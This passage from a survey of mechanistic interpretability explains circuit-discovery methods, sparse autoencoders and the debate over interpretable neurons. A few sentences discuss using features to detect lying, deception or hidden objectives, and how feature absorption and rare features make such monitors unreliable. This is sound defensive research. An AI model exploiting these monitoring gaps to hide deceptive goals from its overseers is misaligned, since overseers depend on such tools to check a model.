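Kramár and colleagues correct the first error by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and reduce the second by repeating the backward pass, removing a different layer's gradient each time. They then run true activation patching on the highest-ranked parts. This exposes false positives, but parts that the estimate ranks near the bottom may never be tested this way. Patching random groups of the remaining parts can put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

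In tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important parts with less computation than any other method tested, and corrections to the method improved it further. It doesn't always work, however. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes when closing brackets, tried edge attribution patching, which applies the same idea to the connections between parts. The resulting circuits did not reproduce the model's performance well enough, so the researchers went back to patching heads directly and kept every MLP layer in the circuit to save computation.

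Conmy and colleagues instead aimed to save human labour. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the model's output and tests the connections leading into each part. It replaces the value carried by one connection with the value from an altered prompt, then compares the model's output probabilities before and after. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it deletes the connection permanently. It then repeats the process further back in the model. For the "1517 to 15" task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

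Because ACDC still tests connections one at a time, it needs a lot of compute for large models. It also tends to miss parts that work against the right answer. Removing a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so an algorithm that keeps only what is needed for a high score discards it. ACDC found none of these heads when it used the logit difference as its measure, and found them only at very low thresholds when it used a measure based on all the output probabilities. The results also depended heavily on the altered prompts. The output is a wiring diagram, so a person still has to work out what each part does.

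### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to Chinchilla, which is about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering subjects from school biology to accounting. Chinchilla got 68% right when it had to answer with a letter. Smaller versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The 7-billion version reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead, which suggests that part of its trouble was matching an answer to its letter.

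The study covers only that matching step and leaves for later work how Chinchilla knows the answer to a sociology question. The behaviour it examines is therefore nearly as narrow as finding the indirect object.

The team avoided most of the computation by starting with direct effects. Since the final residual stream is a sum, one run per prompt is enough to calculate what every head and MLP layer adds to the logits for A, B, C and D. Over 128 prompts, 45 parts (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. The researchers then replaced the activations of all 45 at once with those from a question with a different correct letter. Chinchilla switched to the other question's letter with most of its usual accuracy.

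The heads fell into four rough groups. Correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, uniform heads attend to all four about equally, and amplification heads seem to strengthen information that is already present. Other heads, earlier in the network, carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct-letter heads use it.

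The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. Later parts may have compensated, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

The team then asked what information the correct-letter heads use. They found that they could replace the 128 numbers in each query and key with three without losing performance on the original questions. In that three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that the space represents "the Nth item in a list". If so, the same three dimensions should still work with other labels.

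The compressed heads worked only partly when the prompt was altered. Changing the punctuation between answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced ABCD with random capitals such as OEBP, the compressed heads reproduced only a third to a half of the effect on the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, but this was a weaker test because Chinchilla also did poorly on that version. The heads apparently use both a general notion of list position and something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe the heads, but warned that its variable names were accurate only to a first approximation.

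Researchers could still locate the relevant parts of the larger model, at least for the last stage of the computation, but they could not fully explain what those parts represent. Size may not be the main reason, since Wang and colleagues had also failed to work out exactly what the position signal was in a model 600 times smaller. Neither team had existing mathematics, like that of rotations for modular addition, to suggest what the parts might represent.

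### Newer circuits

Researchers still use small models for this work. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to indirect objects in GPT-2 small, partly because its findings could be compared with the known circuit. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) identified a five-stage circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B. They chose brackets partly because a known algorithm gives the exact value of every intermediate step. They also write that researchers still assemble such accounts by hand, one task at a time, and that the results depend on the choice of intervention.

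Other recent papers study less artificial behaviour. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a logical argument into steps, such as reading the facts, matching them to a rule and choosing that rule, and patches different positions in the prompt to find the attention heads responsible for each step. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that distinguish living from non-living things. It uses a refined form of attribution patching to propose a circuit, then compares it with randomly chosen connections and checks whether it transfers to related tasks.

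The software has also improved. *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers 13 discovery algorithms in one package, but the user still has to express the behaviour as pairs of clean and altered prompts. This is easy when the right and wrong answers differ by one word, but much harder when the behaviour is how far a model helps with a suspicious request. The answer may run to several paragraphs, and changing how harmful the request is may also change its difficulty and tone.

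Dividing the model into parts is another difficulty. Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP layer as one part, which hid what its individual neurons were doing. They also thought that heads and neurons probably have different functions in different contexts. If so, a label such as "correct-letter head" describes what the head does on multiple-choice questions but may not describe much of what it does elsewhere.

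## Learned features as units of explanation

The heads and layers in these circuits are large, and each probably does several jobs. Neurons are much smaller but often no easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The same model represents Arabic script, but no neuron is devoted to it. The neuron that tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

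Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to train models whose neurons each respond to a single feature, by letting very few neurons be active at once. This failed, and a model with one neuron shows why. Suppose every text has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron is active only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features.

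The team then left the model unchanged and looked for better coordinates, like those the Fourier transform had provided for modular addition. Nobody knows the right transform for a language model, so the team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find it. Many researchers adopted this approach, although some now argue that neurons are adequate units of explanation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

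An SAE takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more directions than x has dimensions.

1. The encoder computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.
2. A sparsity constraint keeps most of these activations at zero. In the original method it is a penalty in the loss.
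3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
4. The loss combines the reconstruction error with the penalty: |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ, for directions of length 1. A larger λ means fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder over millions or billions of activations, while the language model itself stays fixed.

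In an invented example, the activation is x = (3.2, 2, 1, 0) and the dictionary has six features. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every bᵢ is −0.1, and b is zero, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 3.1 | 3 |
| Cooking | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 2.1 | 2 |
| Question | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1.1 | 1 |
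| Legal wording | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Computer code | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| List | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −3.2 | 0 |

Three features are active, and the decoder adds three times the first direction, twice the second and once the third. The result is (3, 2, 1, 0), which differs from the original by 0.2 in one coordinate, so the squared error is 0.04. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.06, and the loss is 0.10. The four original numbers had no individual meaning, but a person can read the three active features as strongly French, fairly culinary and probably a question.

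An SAE's features come without names, so researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active, or have a language model read them, and write a description. They can then force the feature on or off and check whether the output changes as expected.

Because the penalty grows with activation size, the SAE tends to underestimate large activations, as when 3.1 became 3 in the example. This side effect is called shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided it by replacing the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). With k = 3 and no bias, the example's activations would be 3.1, 2.1 and 1.1, and the squared error would fall to 0.01. Another common SAE variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

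### From one layer to 671 billion parameters

| Model | Year | Features in the dictionary | Reported reconstruction quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | 2023 | 512 to 131,072 | 79% of the layer's benefit kept with 4,096 features, 94.5% with 131,072 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | At least 65% of the variation in the activations |
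| GPT-4 | 2024 | 16 million | Text prediction as good as 10% of GPT-4's training compute would give |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 28,672 in the mathematics dictionary | None in the announcement |

The first row comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations. The percentages compare the model's loss when the SAE's output is substituted for the neurons' activations to its loss when those activations are set to zero. One of the 4,096 features responded to Arabic script. Arabic characters made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The same team trained a second transformer from different random weights and found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic feature.

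It was unclear whether this would work on a commercial model until Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. Many of the features were abstract. One responded both to discussions of security flaws and to code that contained them. When the team forced this feature to five times its highest observed activation, Claude wrote a C program that had a buffer overflow. Other features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, though the SAE had been trained only on text.

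The team also found features for lying and power-seeking, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For example, a model trained on a lot of fiction would need a concept of betrayal to predict the next word.

A feature's name can also mislead, because researchers usually choose it from the strongest activations. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature responds more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of its activations have nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Focusing on strong activations is reasonable because they affect the output more, but anyone using the feature as a detector would also have to deal with the weak ones.

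Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. They found scaling laws in which larger dictionaries gave steadily better reconstructions, but the curves fitted much better when they assumed that some error would remain at any size. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes features for behaviour such as backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Strengthening a division feature could make R1 divide instead of multiply when asked "What is 1024 times 2?"

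R1 has 671 billion parameters, but Goodfire's mathematics dictionary for it is small. According to the settings in *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, this SAE reads vectors of 7,168 numbers and has four times that many features, with 128 active at once. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had over a thousand times as many features. Goodfire trained the mathematics dictionary only on a large set of mathematical reasoning, and a second one on general reasoning, so neither had to cover everything R1 has learned. Both dictionaries are better evidence that the software can handle a model of this size than that a dictionary can describe what such a model has learned.

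Outside researchers mostly work with smaller models. According to Barez and colleagues, the main open dictionaries for models above 10 billion parameters are Gemma Scope and its 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, which cover Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models. Goodfire also released SAEs for two of Meta's Llama models, with an average of 91 features active at once in the 8-billion-parameter model and 121 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Goodfire has since withdrawn the demo and API it built on the larger model, according to a February 2026 note on *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. More recently, Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reported collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of Moonshot AI's K3.

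### The cost of rare concepts

The compute needed to train an SAE grows roughly with the number of features times the number of training tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for an SAE trained on GPT-4 activations to stop improving grew as the number of features to the power 0.65. Doubling the number of features therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and about three times as much compute.

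Rare concepts need very large dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary. A concept's frequency in the training text best predicted whether it had its own feature. As a rule of thumb, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. The model's activations may still represent a concept without its own feature by combining broader ones. For example, "large city, not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

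Templeton and colleagues thought they might be orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They expected that extracting every feature from every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than it took to train Claude.

Many features in a large dictionary also do nothing. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the 1-million dictionary was dead, 35% of the 4-million one and 65% of the 34-million one, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. This problem is largely fixable. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features without countermeasures, but only 7% in their GPT-4 dictionary after they started the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features on the remaining error.

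### Dictionaries that disagree

Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 features had three, of which one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third seemed to have no pattern until the team decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that contained ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for that distinction, and the ability to reveal such distinctions is the best argument for learning a dictionary instead of training a classifier for each concept on a researcher's list.

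The number of features found for a concept can depend on the size of the dictionary, which makes it hard to say what a feature is. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary became two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-feature one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary is a summary of a large one, in which case the exact size matters less. But a circuit with one San Francisco node and a circuit with eleven are different explanations, and the model itself does not determine which is right.

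In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding in some of the cases it should cover. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may stay at zero on "short" because a feature specific to that word has absorbed part of the general feature's direction.

The loss function encourages this, as the French example shows. Suppose another dictionary contains the directions "French cooking", (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and "French question", (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). It can rebuild (3, 2, 1, 0) from 2.83 times the first and 1.41 times the second. This uses two features instead of three, and their activations sum to 4.24 instead of 6, so the penalty is lower for the same reconstruction. If the dictionary also has a general "French text" feature, that feature can be zero on this text even though the text is French.

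Absorption makes a feature unreliable for monitoring. A "deception" feature might respond to most deception but miss the kind for which the dictionary has a more specific feature. Researchers can look for absorption by training a simple probe for the same concept and finding inputs on which the probe responds and the feature does not. This requires them to know the concept and have labelled examples, which the dictionary was supposed to make unnecessary.

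The French example also shows that two dictionaries can describe the same activation equally well in different terms. In practice, Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on the same data from different random starting values, often fewer than half of the features match. Common and clear features tend to recur, which fits the Arabic result, while rare ones vary a lot. This is a problem for researchers looking for an undisclosed objective, because its features may well be rare.

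If the true feature directions are nearly perpendicular, an activation can be written as a sparse combination of them in essentially one way, and training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover that combination. But if many of them point in similar directions, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation. Barez and colleagues think such overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. Recent work tries to reduce it by fine-tuning the language model together with its SAE, but this changes the model that researchers set out to explain.

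More fundamentally, activations may not consist of separate items with one meaning each. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that much SAE work assumes not only superposition but also that every dictionary element has a meaning a person can interpret in isolation. The modular-addition network is a small counterexample. It represents numbers as positions on a circle, so a cosine means little without the matching sine.

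### What the dictionary leaves out

An explanation made of SAE features describes the reconstruction x̂, but the language model uses the original activation x. Researchers can measure how much the difference matters by replacing x with x̂ while the model runs.

How well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) appears to preserve a model's performance depends heavily on the measure used. Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 and compared the damage with that of replacing the activations with zeros. By this measure, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the performance, but zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The team preferred to estimate how much training compute a model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, which was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

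Later training brings ever smaller improvements in loss, so this doesn't mean that the dictionary missed 90% of what GPT-4 had learned. Those improvements still make up a large part of the difference between a leading model and an older one. The 79% and 94.5% for the one-layer model also use zeroed activations as the baseline, and Bricken and colleagues advised treating them with great caution. In the modular-addition network, by comparison, the loss barely rose when formulas replaced most of the neurons.

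Replacing neurons with formulas was also a harder test, because the formulas were the researchers' explanation of those neurons. An SAE substitution replaces activations with feature values that may have no explanation. In an equivalent test for an SAE, a language model would predict each feature's activation from its written description, and the original model would then run on those predictions. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this naively for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens, at 2023 prices.

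Some of the remainder may come from how models spread their work across layers. Templeton and colleagues suspect that it often makes no difference in training which layer computes a feature, so one feature may be spread over several. A dictionary for the middle layer can't fully capture a feature that later layers help to build. This is one reason researchers who trace whole computations often use transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer does instead of reconstructing its activations.

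Better reconstruction alone would not solve these problems. A TopK dictionary with k = 1 and unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing each one as its own entry, but it would explain nothing. Barez and colleagues also report that SAE variants with a better balance between reconstruction error and sparsity don't reliably do better in applications.

### Similar scores from random networks

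Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, researchers often rely on automated interpretability scores. A language model reads examples of a feature's activity and writes an explanation. It then sees new examples with some words marked, and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks fall where the feature was active. A high score means the explanation predicts where the feature is active.

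Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores depend on the model having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the trained model and on versions with random weights. One version was the model before its first training step. For two others, they drew new weights at random with the same mean and spread as the trained ones, either for the whole network or for everything except the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. They then scored a sample of 100 features from each SAE.

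In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Several other standard measures, including how well the SAE reconstructed the activations, were also often similar between the two. But the method can fail, since scores were close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

Heap and colleagues found that features in trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed low, and features tended to respond to one token or a few. An explanation such as "active on the word *bridge*" is easy to write and verify, and it can be accurate even for a network that has learned nothing. Random weights scramble a token's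 vector, but in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still identify the token.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that an SAE has recovered anything the model learned, though they write that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. They recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline and measuring directly how abstract features are. They leave the cause open. Language may already have a sparse structure that random networks preserve, or random networks may add such structure. Small simulations suggest that both are possible.

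This check worked on small models but seems much less informative on large ones. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control on their one-layer model and found mostly single-token features, plus others they could not interpret. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower than trained ones at 70 million parameters, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

This problem affects the causal experiments less. A random network does not write C programs, so the memory error that Claude produced must depend on something it learned. But researchers have run such experiments on only a small, mostly hand-picked share of the features, and for the rest they usually cite the average scores.

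## Neurons as units of explanation

Neurons are part of the model itself, so using them avoids the lost information and conflicting dictionaries that come with sparse autoencoders. But researchers gave up on neurons when most seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

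Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote the 2020 paper on circuits in image models that made polysemantic neurons well known, and he started a project at OpenAI to label neurons automatically. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and the 2020 paper presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. These extra cases matter because almost any two pictures have something in common in hindsight.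 HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

The 2020 paper also described a car detector whose output seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Researchers took this as an example of superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

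Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. In this account, a neuron that detects one feature comes to detect related features during training, then features related to those. In a language model, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, unrelated features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas Cammarata's explanation is that the network treats them as similar. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first separating arbitrary mixtures of features.

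Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron calculation fits either idea, because it doesn't depend on whether the features that share the neuron are related.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining the image model InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with newer architectural components but the same size and training data, he puts the share at 99% to 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the superposition account, unrelated concepts share neurons when a model lacks room, so the small versions should have had many such neurons. He found neurons for coarser concepts instead, such as one for many kinds of car. This is a real test of the account, although Cammarata himself judged what was interpretable and nobody has peer reviewed the work.

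Even if he is right about how neurons acquire their meanings, the "do it yourself" neuron would be awkward to use, because someone who labelled it "iy" and used it as a detector would get false positives from articles about shelving. In a passage thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata suggests treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That is reasonable, but it changes which neurons count as clean.

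### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The neurons in the modular-addition network have only one pole, because that network turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron in a Qwen model computes two numbers from the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

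activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

SiLU barely changes large positive numbers and keeps negative ones close to zero. If the gate is 3 and the up value is 2, the activation is 5.7. If the up value is −2, the activation is −5.7. With the gate at −3 and the up value at 2, it is only −0.28, so the neuron is nearly off. The model multiplies the activation by a fixed output vector, w, and adds the result to the residual stream, so the first case adds 5.7w and the second subtracts it.

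A neuron's two poles can have different functions, so a neuron with two clean poles may still have two unrelated meanings. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles.

Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Readers compared this with the 90%, but the earlier project examined whole neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model, with different tools and a different standard. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, randomly sampled 500 of its 307,200 neurons, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning.

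The model is the same, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or a looser standard. Little of it is due to chance, because the sampling error with 500 neurons is about four percentage points either way.

Better tools clearly explain some cases in which a neuron seems to respond to unrelated things. One neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated functions because the labelling tool used only earlier text, whereas the neuron often detects that "boat" comes next. Another responded to "pr", to some base64-encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

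The percentages also depend on what counts as a separate meaning. The Titanic neuron activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines, which a person can call offshoots or separate meanings. Cammarata acknowledges this and says that a single score isn't very important.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history", but several interpretability researchers were much less excited. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

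Nanda's objection is hard to dismiss, because a patient researcher can find something in common across many odd collections. One way to settle this would be to give the same auditors artificial neurons, each made by combining two unrelated real neurons, and count how often the auditors still report one main function.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a study of several kinds of language model, found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept were consistently polysemantic. However, different concepts tended to activate the same neuron at different strengths, with little overlap, so the strength of an activation could help show which concept the neuron is responding to.

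### Testing descriptions of neurons

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model that, like Kimi K3, sends each token through only a few of its experts.

They first asked how many active neurons the model needs at once. In each forward pass, they kept the strongest activations in the experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2.0 would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6%. The neurons they removed differed from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that 92% of neurons are useless.

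The 2.9% rise may still matter, because small differences in loss can correspond to a lot of training, as Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-4 showed. This experiment also shows which activations matter but does not explain them, because it left the strongest ones at their true values instead of replacing neurons with formulas as the toy-network experiment did.

They next traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output in different contexts, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

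Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. A separate model then had to use the description.

| Task | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether the neuron will be active in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Predict its activation on each token, where activation is high | 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron recovered | The most damage that could be recovered |
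| Write text that activates it | Stronger activation than any observed | A corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. "Active on text about Colorado" would distinguish most relevant passages from random ones even if the neuron responded to text about anywhere in the Rocky Mountains. Comparing against text about Utah would be a better test. The writing task shows that the description identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but other things may activate it too.

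The 73% figure is the most informative. It comes from running the model with the judge's predictions in place of the neuron's true activations, which is much closer to the toy-network experiment. It also partly addresses Heap and colleagues' concern about high scores on random networks, since a description scores well only if it restores the model's performance. But the test covers only the damage from ablating one neuron when it is strongly active. Replacing thousands of neurons at once would be harder because the errors could accumulate.

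Other research supports using neurons to explain particular behaviours. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made from MLP neurons were as sparse as those made from SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. The researchers also found small sets of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state.

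### Reading what a neuron adds

Most labels for neurons describe the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead asked what neurons contribute to the model's output.

They interpreted each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, a tool that Anthropic had introduced earlier in the year. The simplest way to interpret a vector from the middle of a model is to multiply it by the output matrix and see which words get high scores. But the model has not finished with the vector at that point, because later layers may transform it. The J-lens estimates the effect of those layers first:

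word scores = output matrix × norm(J × v).

Here v is the vector and norm is the model's final rescaling step. J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the final residual stream changes as each number in the earlier one changes.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the output matrix maps the first to "Paul" and the second to "John". A neuron adds (1, 0), which the output matrix alone would map to "Paul". If the later layers move whatever is in the first position to the second, then J × (1, 0) = (0, 1), and the J-lens correctly gives "John".

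Like attribution patching, this is a linear estimate, so it can be wrong when later layers respond nonlinearly. It also expresses everything as single tokens, which works better for a name like "John" than for an idea that takes a sentence to explain. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that the tool was available for 12 open models by July 2026.

Shone and Dunlap used it to examine three common objections to neurons as units of explanation and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

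The first objection to using neurons as units of explanation is that individual neurons respond to unrelated inputs. But a neuron can have the same effect for inputs that look unrelated. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron makes "John" more likely both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's activation is negative in these cases, so the model subtracts its output vector. An existing automated description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John.

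A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different inputs, which its two poles make easy.

The second objection is that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different places. When the researchers moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This would make long explanations easier to build, because the same vocabulary could describe neurons throughout most of the model.

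The third is that models spread facts across many neurons. Here the old view held up: researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still make sense of them. (In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers use neurons to detect harmful text and to audit models.)

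### More neurons per token

All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The results come from an unreviewed post on the forum LessWrong, so they need independent checking.

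In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rises about 20-fold, from about 14,000 of 37,000 to about 286,000 of 1.33 million, because the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons. The same pattern appeared in the three other families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

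| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the post, inneratom-ai also questions how sparse the Goodfire model is. Tigges and colleagues left one shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when this expert is included, compared with 7.8% in the other experts. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

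A second concern is that neurons in an expert receive only the tokens that the model's router sends there. If the router already groups similar tokens, the neurons will look selective even if they do little to distinguish tokens themselves. In two other models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. The post reports no such result for the Goodfire model, whose routing depends much less on which word a token is.

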